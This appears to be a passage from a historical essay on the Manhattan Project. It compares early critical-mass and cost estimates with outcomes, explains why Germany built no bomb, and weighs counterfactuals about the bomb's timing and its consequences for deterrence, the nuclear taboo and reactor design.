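In August 1939 Szilard, urged on by his fellow Hungarian émigrés Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. They told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium would almost certainly be possible very soon. In October Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs.

Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and the committee mainly produced reports. By early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the government released in August 1945, Smyth reports that in the summer of 1940 the Americans were still asking whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances and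 whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale.

By then, two refugees at the University of Birmingham had given the British a reason to take the bomb seriously. Rudolf Peierls, who was born in Germany, had a formula for the critical mass of uranium. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Otto Frisch, who had come to Birmingham in July 1939 and could not return to Copenhagen, suggested applying it to pure uranium-235. The formula gave a critical mass of about 600 grams.

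In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a secret memorandum for the British government, partly because they feared that German scientists had had the same idea. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they estimated the critical size at "about one pound" and judged the cost "certainly not prohibitive". According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), the memorandum led directly to the creation of the MAUD Committee, the British body that studied the question from mid-1940. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but it recommended that Britain pursue a uranium bomb with the highest priority.

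Accounts differ on how this conclusion reached the Americans who mattered. In Ord's version, Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. The Australian Academy of Science's *How an Australian kick-started the American atomic bomb project* (2018) describes Oliphant's meeting with Lawrence and Oppenheimer at Berkeley in September 1941. That account draws on Darren Holden's article *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* (2018), so titled because British agencies had told Oliphant to be careful about what he shared.

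But OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says that Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, received the British draft through a liaison office in London in July and went to work on it at once. If so, the American programme depended less on Oliphant than Ord suggests, and the British findings would probably have had their effect without him, though perhaps later. The British work itself would have been much harder to replace. Wellerstein thinks that if matters had stayed as they were in early 1941, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945.

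Bush asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to check the British figures, and it reported in November 1941, a month before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942. In September the project received top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, 120 times as much.

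Ord puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project at about 0.05 per cent of American GDP in one place and at 0.4 per cent in another. His other figures support the larger number. Total spending was about 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP, and 51 per cent of it fell in 1944, so spending that year was about 0.38 per cent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* also gives 0.4 per cent, although it places the peak in 1946.

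Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory", and when he saw the plants he joked that he had been right. He was right about the country but overestimated the burden. At its height the project employed about one in every five hundred American workers, and in total it cost only about as much as nine days of the war.

### How well did the early estimates hold up?

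The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb largely determines the cost of a uranium programme, because every kilogram has to go through isotope separation. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimated critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected escaping neutrons. His calculation was for ordinary uranium, not uranium-235 as Ord states. Frisch later thought of applying the calculation to the pure isotope. The drop from 44 tons to a later estimate of a pound therefore mostly reflects the change of material, and isn't a fair measure of how far off Perrin's estimate was.

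The pound was wrong too, by a factor of nearly eighty. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the modern value for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kg. The reason for the error is clearest in the formula used by the National Academy of Sciences (1941):

R = k × √(ℓ × ℓ_f)

R is the critical radius, ℓ is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, and ℓ_f is the average distance it travels before causing a fission. The constant k depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, and the academy's figures imply a value of about 1.74. Both ℓ and ℓ_f depend on cross-sections, the effective target areas that a nucleus presents to a neutron. A larger fission cross-section means a shorter ℓ_f and a smaller bomb.

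Nobody had pure uranium-235 in 1941, so its fission cross-section for fast neutrons could not be measured directly. The academy thought it lay between 0.5 and 3, in units of 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If it was 3, ℓ is 2.3 cm and ℓ_f is 7 cm, which gives a radius of 7 cm and, at the density of uranium, a mass of about 27 kg. If it was 0.5, the distances are 3.5 and 42 cm, the radius is 21 cm and the mass is about 720 kg. The sixfold uncertainty in the cross-section led to a threefold uncertainty in the radius and a 27-fold uncertainty in the mass, because mass grows with the cube of the radius. A thick reflector halves the radius and cuts the mass to an eighth, so the academy gave a range of 2 to 100 kg for a practical bomb.

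Frisch and Peierls had assumed a cross-section of 10 in the same units. James Chadwick saw that this was far above a value the American physicist Merle Tuve had measured, so their estimate of the critical mass must be too small.

A year after the academy reported, Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, revised the figures again. The main estimates were:

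| | Uranium-235 | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | about 0.5 kg critical | "not prohibitive" | none given |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 11 kg in a bomb | $20 million for the separation plant | material by the end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | $50–100 million for the separation plant | three or four years |
| Bush, December 1942 | 15 kg critical, 25 kg in a bomb | $400 million for the whole programme | good chance by mid-1945 |
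| Outcome | 46 kg critical without a reflector, about 51 kg in the bomb | at least $870 million for the uranium plants, $1.83 billion in all | July and August 1945 |

The cost estimates were the worst of these. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times what the MAUD Committee had expected. The committee described a plant producing 1 kg of enriched uranium a day, enough for three bombs a month, though Ord gives its capacity as ten bombs a year. The American plants produced a little over 1 kg a day in the last months of 1945, so the factor of 40 compares plants of roughly equal output. Bush's estimate, made when construction was about to begin, was still too low by a factor of more than four, though he warned that nobody could estimate the total "even approximately".

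Optimism about the cost may have helped the project. The MAUD Committee called £5 million a "very large expenditure". Nobody knows what its members would have recommended if they had known that the true cost was over £200 million.

The predicted dates were much more accurate. The academy had estimated three or four years, and the first test came three years and eight months later. Bush gave an extremely small chance that regular production of bombs would begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance by the end of that year and a good chance by the middle of 1945.

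These forecasts were conditional. The academy's applied only if the country made every possible effort. Bush's assumed the highest priority for materials and workers, and without that, he wrote, it was "absolutely impossible to predict when this production can be reached". The planners also helped to make their dates come true by saving time rather than money when they had to choose, and by building several kinds of plant at once in case one failed. An outsider who knew the same physics, but not what priority the President would give the project, could not have made Bush's forecast.

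### Why Germany did not build one

Germany had the earliest serious government support, a strong chemical industry and, after it occupied Norway, the world's main heavy-water plant. It also had money for a large weapons programme. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the V-2 rocket at about 2 billion marks and estimates that this burdened the German economy about as heavily as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one. Germany's uranium project received about 10 million marks.

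They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. The isotope-separation complex at Oak Ridge in Tennessee cost about three times as much as the V-2 programme, and by the end of the war it used close to 1 per cent of American electricity. A copy in Germany would have been an easy target for bombers. They think Germany could conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive project by about the middle of 1940, but they consider success very unlikely even then. The Allies took more than five years to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to a test, while a German project begun in mid-1940 would have had only four years before the invasion of Normandy.

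Germany did not begin a project to build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1940 German physicists read an American paper on the new elements beyond uranium, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Werner Heisenberg, had already thought of using one of them in a bomb. An army review praised the idea in February 1942, but nobody had worked on it by then. Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, wrote about half a page on an explosive in a 42-page report on reactors and pictured it as a reactor running out of control. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016), his calculations for the army in 1939 and 1940 did not produce a figure for the critical mass.

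Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle was that nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for a decision. Officials also had little reason to request such a memorandum, since Germany had just defeated France without a bomb. This complicates Ord's tree, in which the scientific ideas and the political commitment are separate requirements. A government is unlikely to commit billions without an estimate, and physicists are less likely to produce an estimate that no one has requested.

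Frisch and Peierls produced theirs in a few days, without an official request. They had trained under many of the same teachers as the physicists who stayed in Germany, so the difference is hard to attribute to ability. Popp and colleagues wonder whether the refugees wanted to be useful to their new country while those who stayed kept their distance from a brutal regime, but admit this is speculation.

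The Nazis' effect on the supply of physicists is easier to establish. Ord reports that ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left Germany soon after Hitler came to power, as did half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933. Some of them later worked on the Allied bomb. A forecaster watching only the physics would have had no reason to expect so many scientists to leave Germany.

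The historian Mark Walker, whose interpretation Popp and colleagues dispute, argues that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. But he agrees that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort. The two sides disagree mostly about what the scientists intended, and neither thinks Germany came close to a bomb.

The Allies did not know this. The MAUD Committee knew that Germany wanted heavy water, and said that its own approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". In December 1942 Bush thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, though he admitted that he had almost no real information. Both were reasoning largely from the technology, assuming that German physicists would work out whatever they could and that the German government would act on it.

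Peierls came closer to the truth by reading the German physics journals to see what his former colleagues were doing. He found no sign of a crash programme. The leading German physicists were still publishing on other subjects, and in 1942 Heisenberg held a symposium on cosmic rays. Ord considers the race reasonable given what the Allies knew, which seems fair, but the American bomb arrived when it did partly because of a mistaken belief about Germany.

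### How much later without the war?

By one estimate, the bomb would have come perhaps a decade later without the war. Scientists such as Szilard pressed for the bomb because they feared Hitler, and a peacetime Congress would have had trouble justifying spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on an unproven weapon.

Others stress that many people had the idea. Tom Siegfried's *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (Science News, 2020) argues that nobody could have foreseen the bomb from the discovery of radioactivity or even of the neutron, but that it was inevitable once scientists knew it was possible. Boaz Barak's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) notes that after the discovery of fission, physicists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States all saw that a bomb was possible. Barak, a computer scientist, expects that without the Manhattan Project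 the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once.

Both views are compatible with the bomb being inevitable. They differ on whether it would have been delayed by "several years" or "a decade", and neither side gives a calculation.

A rough estimate can be made of when a peacetime government would have built the bomb. Much of the American expense came from pursuing uranium and plutonium bombs at once. The plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos together cost about $464 million, roughly a quarter of the total, or 0.19 per cent of a year's GDP. A peacetime government that built only these and spent 0.04 per cent of GDP each year, a tenth of the wartime peak share, would have needed about five years. Adding the three years of small-scale research that the United States did gives a bomb in about 1947, or 1952 if the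 government had also hesitated for five years before committing itself.

The calculation probably underestimates how long a slow programme would have taken, since implosion required an unusual concentration of talent that a small budget might not have attracted. But most of the uncertainty is about how many years of hesitation there would have been, which the physics does not determine.

Some technical considerations favour a shorter delay. Bomb-making was getting cheaper. American and Soviet engineers failed to make centrifuges work for isotope separation during the war, but small teams succeeded soon afterwards using techniques that already existed, and their centrifuges were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Reactors also offered a peaceful route to bomb material. Before the MAUD report, most of the American effort was going into power, and Bush told his superiors in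 1942 that any atomic power plant would inevitably make plutonium as a by-product. Without a war, governments might have built reactors for electricity or ships and found themselves with much of a bomb programme.

Without the war, the Soviet Union would not have shelved its work in 1941, and France, whose physicists had patented a crude bomb design in May 1939, would not have fallen. The estimate of a decade's delay is therefore most plausible for the American bomb. The delay to the first bomb anywhere could well have been shorter, and another country might have built it.

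## Would the bomb have had other consequences if it had arrived earlier or later?

The first bomb could easily have come at another time, but only counterfactuals can address whether its consequences would then have been different. Many historians distrust counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein* quotes Richard Evans's verdict that for understanding history they "aren't any real use at all". But nearly every causal claim implies a counterfactual, as Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. For example, anyone who thinks the war produced the bomb is assuming something about what would have happened without the war.

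### How to judge a counterfactual

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for telling better counterfactuals from worse ones. The analyst should state clearly what changes and what follows. The assumptions that connect the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. The change should rewrite as little established history as possible. The assumptions should also agree with established theory and established statistics, and they should have implications testable on real cases.

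The rule about consistency is easy to break. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because engineers would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster replied that anyone with the technology for cars could also have built railways.

Levy adds James Fearon's rule that the chain from change to effect should be short. Probabilities multiply along a chain, so five steps that each have a 70 per cent chance have only about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of all happening. History can also return to its old course. McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, made this point about the 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku, which many people blame for the escalation in Vietnam. He compared such attacks to streetcars because another would soon come along.

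Wellerstein is more pessimistic. He calls history "a chaotic system" and warns that nobody can know what would have happened if one variable had been different. He still finds it useful to imagine the bomb without Einstein, because doing so shows how little of the programme depended on Einstein.

### If physicists had recognised fission in 1935

Fission could have been discovered earlier with only a tiny change, such as Fermi's group in Rome leaving the foil off a uranium sample. Pearson mentions three possible results. The war might have gone nuclear sooner. Fear of the bomb might have prevented the war, and so allowed the Nazi regime to survive. Or the same fear might have started the war earlier, with each side using conventional weapons to destroy the other's nuclear installations. Pearson doesn't say which is most likely.

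The consequences would have depended on who had the bomb and when. If fission had been discovered in early 1935, the actual interval of six and a half years between discovery and test would have put the first test in the summer of 1941, but much of that time would have fallen in peacetime, when governments were less willing to pay. If a government had waited until war broke out in September 1939 and then taken as long as the Americans took after the National Academy's report, it would have had a bomb in about May 1943.

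Smithsonian magazine's *How Scientific Chance and a Little Luck Helped Usher in the Nuclear* implausibly suggests that Italy might have had nuclear weapons long before the war, with "totally unpredictable consequences". Italy would have had to do in under five years of peacetime what took the Allies more than five years with American money. If isotope separation was beyond Germany's means, as Popp and colleagues conclude, it was certainly beyond Italy's.

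Germany is a more serious candidate. Time's *Atomic Physicist*, a profile of Fermi, holds that a discovery in the mid-1930s would have given the Nazis a long lead "while the democracies still slept". A German project would then have had the years that one begun in 1940 lacked. But every country would have started from the same published results. Britain also had Szilard, who already held a secret patent on the chain reaction. Pearson thinks Szilard would surely have followed up Noddack's suggestion if he had heard of it. A German lead would also have required the German government to want a bomb, and in 1940 it showed little interest in one.

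If the bomb had arrived earlier, there could have been a nuclear war in Europe by 1943, but the state with the bomb would also have needed a way to deliver it. The plutonium bomb of 1945 weighed over five tons and was five feet across. Neither of the main American heavy bombers in Europe could carry it. The British Lancaster could have carried the slimmer uranium bomb, but it entered service only in 1942. In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein had imagined a bomb carried into a port by boat.

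Deterrence would have required each side to believe that the other could strike back. According to *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?* (Wellerstein, 2013), American officials talked of the bomb as a deterrent until early 1944. In August 1943 Vannevar Bush was still telling Roosevelt that the country might have to withstand "the first punishing blows". As officials came to doubt that Germany had a bomb, they began to plan on using their own first. Their plans changed with their view of the enemy even though the physics stayed the same, which is better evidence that the setting mattered than any imagined history.

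Attacks on nuclear plants are also plausible, since states have made them. The Allies sabotaged and bombed the Norwegian heavy-water plant in 1943. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a war, but its attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 started one. These cases make Pearson's third possibility credible, but they don't show that it would have happened in the 1930s.

The effects of the bomb arriving just one year earlier are easier to trace. Wellerstein thinks the first test might have come in July 1944 if the Americans had become convinced in 1940, as British scientists had. Germany would still have been fighting. At the end of December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, Roosevelt asked General Groves whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan.

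Groves raised practical objections. The United States had no B-29 bombers in Europe, and the Germans would try hard to shoot down and examine a new type of aircraft. In May 1943 American planners had leaned towards the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a target, partly because they thought Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. But Groves recounted these objections in the early 1960s, and Wellerstein suspects that he had tidied up his reasons by then. Roosevelt's question shows that an atomic attack on Germany was conceivable, but perhaps no more than that.

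The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expects much larger consequences from the one-year change. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, he argues that Groves should have persisted with centrifuges for isotope separation, which would have produced a bomb by the spring of 1944. In his novel, the Americans drop it on Berlin. He expects that the war would then have ended sooner, Soviet troops would not have reached central Europe, about ten million more people would have survived, and a treaty would have banned the hydrogen bomb.

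The first step is somewhat plausible, because small teams did build good centrifuges soon after the war. The treaty is much more doubtful, because it depends on every step before it and because a quick victory won with an atomic bomb could just as easily have made governments want a bigger one.

### If there had been no world war

Suppose instead that Hahn and Strassmann find fission in December 1938, but no world war follows and no government starts a crash programme. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, an essay by the journalist Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring, imagines that Germany's government fights the Depression successfully after 1930, so Hitler never takes power. In this scenario, physicists build a few research reactors over several years and ask whether the technology can produce electricity at a reasonable price. Military uses come later, as tanks came after the internal combustion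 engine.

Removing Hitler changes more than the war. Meitner would stay in Berlin, Szilard would have no reason to leave, and the experiments of 1938 might go differently. Fission would probably still be discovered at about the same time, since Paris and Berkeley were so close to finding it. The aftermath would change more, because the scientists who pressed for a bomb as refugees would not have been refugees.

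How a historian removes the war from the counterfactual therefore affects the result. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (University of Turku, 2020), a blog post by Virmajoki, illustrates this with breakfast. A kitchen with no oatmeal still has bread if the children ate the oatmeal, but it probably has no bread if nobody went shopping.

Suppose Hitler takes power but dies in 1938, and his successors avoid war. Peierls is already in Birmingham, Europe has rearmed, and its governments fear each other, so a military programme is easier to imagine than in Yglesias's version. This is also the better counterfactual by Levy's standards, because one leader can die without much else changing at first, whereas a different political system would have affected almost everything.

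In such a world, the United States, Britain, France, Germany or the Soviet Union might have built the first bomb. A peacetime American programme might have produced one between about 1947 and 1952. Europe would have been at peace, but Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and that war continues in both versions.

The most likely difference is that nobody would have dropped an atomic bomb on a city within a month of the first test. An arms race could still have followed. Fear of Hitler drove the American programme, and fear of Stalin could have driven a later one, much as another incident would have provided a reason to escalate in Vietnam.

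### If the first bomb had come after Stalin

A delay into the mid-1950s might have removed one obstacle to international control of nuclear weapons. The proposals made after 1945 failed partly because Stalin distrusted them, and his successors might have been more willing to negotiate after he died on 5 March 1953. But the United States had not been very interested in an agreement either, and Stalin's death would not have changed that.

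The effects of a later bomb also depend on why it was delayed. Without a world war, Soviet troops would not have reached Berlin, and there is little reason to expect the same Cold War, the same proposals or even the same date for Stalin's death. In a more consistent scenario, the war still happens but the United States decides, as the other powers did, against an all-out effort to build a bomb. This requires only that American leaders find the British evidence unconvincing in 1941. The American and Soviet armies then meet in Germany in 1945, and neither country has a bomb.

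In this version, however, it is hard to explain a delay until 1953. If the United States had begun a serious programme in 1946 and taken three years and eight months, it would have had a bomb by about 1950, while Stalin was still alive. Advocates of the later date have to assume several years of hesitation during a period of growing hostility.

Several states might have acquired the bomb at nearly the same time, as Barak expects. The United States would then not have had its four years as the only nuclear power. Fear of retaliation might have restrained everyone from the start. But states with only a few bombs, all vulnerable to attack, would also have had a reason to strike first. The historical record doesn't show which pressure would have been stronger.

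A delay of a few months is easier to assess. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, argues that the United States closed off a future without nuclear weapons in December 1944. By then it was clear that Germany had no viable bomb project, but the Americans sped up their own so that they could use the bomb during the war. According to a comment by Groves's biographer Stan Norris on Wellerstein's article, the original schedule of DuPont, the company that built Hanford, would not have provided enough plutonium for a test until mid-October 1945, or for a combat bomb until mid-November at the earliest.

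The American invasion of Japan was due to begin on 1 November. Without the acceleration at Hanford, there would have been no plutonium bomb for Nagasaki in August, though the uranium bomb for Hiroshima did not depend on Hanford. This conclusion follows from the schedule and the dates alone. It is much harder to conclude that a delay would have led to a world without nuclear weapons, because the plants were already in place and the Soviet Union had its own programme, aided by spies.

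### The norm against nuclear use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this largely to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using such weapons is wrong even when they would help. If the taboo grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it resulted from the setting in which the bomb arrived.

According to Slow Boring, American commanders initially had authority to use atomic bombs as they became available, as with any other weapon. Wellerstein argues that Truman had not received a detailed briefing on how the military would use them. In an interview with AIP, Wellerstein says the bombings therefore surprised Truman, who developed a deep aversion to using the weapons again and insisted on presidential control over them. That set a precedent for later presidents. A bomb that first exploded in a peacetime test would not have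 given Truman the same experience.

It is much less clear that the norm would have been weaker. People who had never seen a ruined city might have taken the weapon less seriously, but a weapon that nobody had used might have been easier to rule out altogether. Genealogies of Modernity's *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that anyone judging the decision to drop the bomb should also consider the harm that might have followed from not dropping it. For example, the bomb might first have been used some years later, when bombs were larger and more than one country had them. But this assumes that leaders learned restraint from Hiroshima and would not have learned it otherwise.

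Tannenwald's critics doubt that a moral norm explains so much of why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it had a clear military advantage over a conventional one. Other critics emphasise fear of retaliation. Slow Boring gives some credit to wise leaders but adds that nuclear weapons are not very useful and did not help the United States in Vietnam or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

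If fear of retaliation and the bomb's limited usefulness explain most of the restraint, much the same restraint could have developed if the bomb had arrived in peacetime. The record of non-use cannot settle this, because non-use would be expected under any of these explanations. Truman's aversion to using the bomb and presidential control over it can be traced to the events of 1945 with some confidence, but the eight decades of restraint cannot.

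### Why most power reactors use ordinary water

The setting also affected the technology itself. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. The most common type, the pressurised water reactor, began as an engine for submarines. The US Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater for long periods, and it cared more about a compact engine than about cheap electricity. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, used such a reactor in the 1950s. The first American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957, used a reactor originally intended for an aircraft carrier.

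The blog Athenarium summarises the physicist Freeman Dyson's account of what happened next. Many experts thought a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor could be more efficient and safer. But nobody had built one at full size, and developing it would have taken at least twelve years, so utilities bought the design that was ready. Dyson says the industry jumped on the bandwagon too soon. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan described the same history as a case of lock-in, in which an early lead becomes hard to reverse because a technology improves as people build and use it.

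A worse reactor design can win even when every buyer chooses sensibly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that the cost of a reactor falls by 20 per cent each time the number built doubles. The eighth reactor of the leading design then costs 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of what the first one cost. A rival design is better, and its first reactor costs 70 per cent as much as the leader's first. A utility will still buy the leading design because it is now cheaper. If companies had built eight of the rival, its cost would have fallen to 0.7 × 0.51, or about 36 per cent of the cost of the leader's first reactor.

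The fuel that light-water reactors need also connects them to the bomb. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that these reactors cannot run on natural uranium. They need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which the United States could produce because it had built enrichment plants for weapons. Without a bomb programme, early reactors would more likely have used graphite or heavy water.

Reactor choices in other countries provide a partial test. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 with gas-cooled graphite reactors, whose main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Canada developed heavy-water reactors. The same physics thus led to different reactors in different countries. But France started with gas-cooled reactors and switched to light water around 1970, perhaps because of the American head start, or perhaps because light water was the better commercial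 choice.

In Slow Boring, Yglesias makes the larger claim that military origins harmed civilian nuclear power. In the United States, one agency controlled both weapons and reactors, and nuclear plants had a separate regulatory system from other power stations. He thinks coal would have lost its cost advantage if coal and nuclear plants had faced the same safety rules. He also argues that protests against missiles strengthened the movement against reactors, and points to surveys in which support for nuclear power rises when the question mentions electricity.

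Yglesias calls this claim speculative, and it is weaker than the argument about lock-in. Military money also paid for enrichment plants, early reactors and the training of engineers. He concedes that without the war commercial reactors would have come later, and accidents might have frightened the public no matter who had paid for the first designs. He doesn't estimate how much later reactors would have come or how many more countries would have built them, which he would need to do to show that the bomb did more harm than good to nuclear power.

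### Does the guesswork weaken the argument?

The scenarios agree most about events close in time to the first bomb. A quick attack on a city required a war in progress and an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. An earlier bomb might have met those conditions with a different target, but a peacetime bomb would not have met them. The early choice of reactors is nearly as well supported. The scenarios disagree about the Cold War, arms control and the long-term norm against using nuclear weapons, and each writer's conclusions on these subjects depend heavily on the writer's existing political beliefs.

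This disagreement does not support the argument. The first premise requires the probability of a consequence to differ between settings, and not knowing those probabilities does not show that they differ. Levy notes that many careful counterfactual studies conclude that the outcome would have been the same. Some historians think the First World War would have come even if the assassin in Sarajevo had missed. Similarly, a nuclear arms race might have followed almost any first bomb.

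The uncertainty is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy. If Wellerstein is right that history is chaotic, even a forecaster who knew the setting perfectly could not predict its distant consequences. Conditional forecasts would then be useful mainly for the first few years after a technology arrives. In the University of Turku post, Virmajoki proposes mapping several possible histories, using different theories of how societies work, instead of looking for the single most likely one. This helps planners who want to prepare for more than one future, but it is less helpful as a test of the argument, because a supporter and a sceptic can each find a theory that produces the history they want.

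## Which consequences could be worked out from the physics alone?

Between 1914 and 1946, novelists, physicists and a naval theorist described what atomic weapons would do to the world, and some of them got a great deal right. Their successes are the strongest evidence against the argument. If they reasoned from the physics, forecasts based on the technology alone can get much more right than the argument implies.

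### Wells's war of 1956

H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Atomic Science* (2014), the novel describes a world war in 1956 in which England and France fight Germany and Austria. Its atomic bombs explode continuously, and one leaves something like the crater of a small volcano.

Wells got the idea of a continuous explosion from radioactivity. He imagined a substance that released its energy faster than radium but still over a long time. A real atomic bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, through a chain reaction that nobody thought of until 1933. He took the novel's politics from 1914, when Europe's major powers already belonged to opposing alliances. Austria-Hungary broke up four years later, and the first atomic attack came in 1945, on Japan. The novel ends with a world government,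 which has never been formed.

Wells was right that a single aircraft could wreck a city and that the city could do little about it. He needed only Soddy's view of the energy in atoms and the assumption that somebody would find a way to release it to conclude this. His novel also sparked Szilard's interest in atomic energy, so Wells may have helped his own forecast come true.

### What Frisch and Peierls deduced

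Frisch and Peierls wrote their March 1940 memorandum in two halves, one for physicists and one for officials. In the technical half, they first had to show that the bomb would explode properly. The number of neutrons in a chain reaction grows as e^(t/τ), where t is time and τ is the time the number takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). With slow neutrons, τ is at least 10⁻⁴ seconds, so long that the uranium would push itself apart before the reaction had gone far.

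In pure uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls calculated, a fast neutron travels only 2.6 cm before it causes another fission, which makes τ about 4 × 10⁻⁹ seconds. Starting from one neutron, the number of neutrons matches the number of nuclei in a kilogram after:

ln(2.56 × 10²⁴) × τ ≈ 56 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ seconds

This is fast enough for much of the uranium to split before it flies apart. They estimated that a 4.7 kg sphere would release 4 × 10¹³ joules, or nearly 10 kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons, according to Ord. The agreement is partly luck, because their estimate of the critical mass was far too low and the real bomb needed much more uranium.

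In the half for officials, they went from the explosion to a policy:

1. One bomb would destroy life over an area about the size of the centre of a big city, and no structure could resist it.
2. Radioactive material would kill people who entered the area days later, and perhaps people several miles downwind.
3. No shelters would therefore be effective and usable on a large scale.
4. If Germany had the bomb, the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".
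5. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb.
6. Britain should therefore start at once, even if it did not intend to attack anyone with the bomb.

The first two steps depend only on physics, but the third also depends on how many people need protection. In the technical half of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls wrote that deep cellars or tunnels might be fairly safe from radiation if they had a supply of clean air. A government could protect a few officials this way, but not a whole city.

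The fourth step depends on more than physics. Britain might also have tried to destroy the German plant, evacuate its cities or negotiate. A counter-threat works only on leaders who care about losing their own cities, and Frisch and Peierls did not argue that Hitler did. The time estimate in the fifth step was wrong by years, but the error doesn't weaken the conclusion, since a country that needs five years has even more reason to start early.

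The reasoning was still remarkable. Two physicists worked out the basic idea of nuclear deterrence five years before anyone had a bomb, though they wrote in the same document that they did not feel competent to discuss strategy.

Some of their other conclusions were less successful. They thought a separation plant might be small enough to escape notice, but the American one was enormous. They also thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain because it would kill so many civilians. But four and a half years later, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Churchill agreed that the Allies might use it against Japan. By then Britain had spent years bombing German cities, and British views about killing civilians had changed even though the physics of the bomb had not.

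Even the radioactivity depended partly on how people used the weapon. The bombs dropped on Japan exploded high in the air, which spread the blast more widely and left much less radioactive material on the ground than Frisch and Peierls had expected.

### Heinlein's radioactive dust

The American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein published "Solution Unsatisfactory" in May 1941. In the story, the United States develops a radioactive dust, Britain drops it on Berlin, and the war ends in 1945. There is no defence against the dust, and other industrial countries can soon make it. The Americans try to use their brief monopoly to disarm everyone else, but have to fight a short war against a Eurasian power that has made its own dust. One man ends up ruling the world through the force that controls the weapon.

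Heinlein correctly predicted the country, the war, the year and that the monopoly would be short. He was wrong about the weapon, the target and what the United States would do with its monopoly. The country made no attempt to disarm the world by force during the four years the monopoly lasted. Heinlein's premises included a good deal of politics. Panshin, in *The Abyss of Wonder*, notes that the magazine's editor reported that Heinlein's original title was "Foreign Policy", and that the story's opening lines present American foreign policy as the subject.

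The correct country and year are also less impressive given how many people were guessing. Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website about past visions of the future, estimates that hundreds or possibly thousands of articles, books, comic strips, films and radio programmes used the idea of atomic power in the decades before the bomb. If 300 stories each had a 1 per cent chance of matching the real country, war and year, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. Other writers who had heard the same news about uranium set atomic energy thousands of years in the future, and few people remember those stories as forecasts.

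### Bohr and the Franck committee

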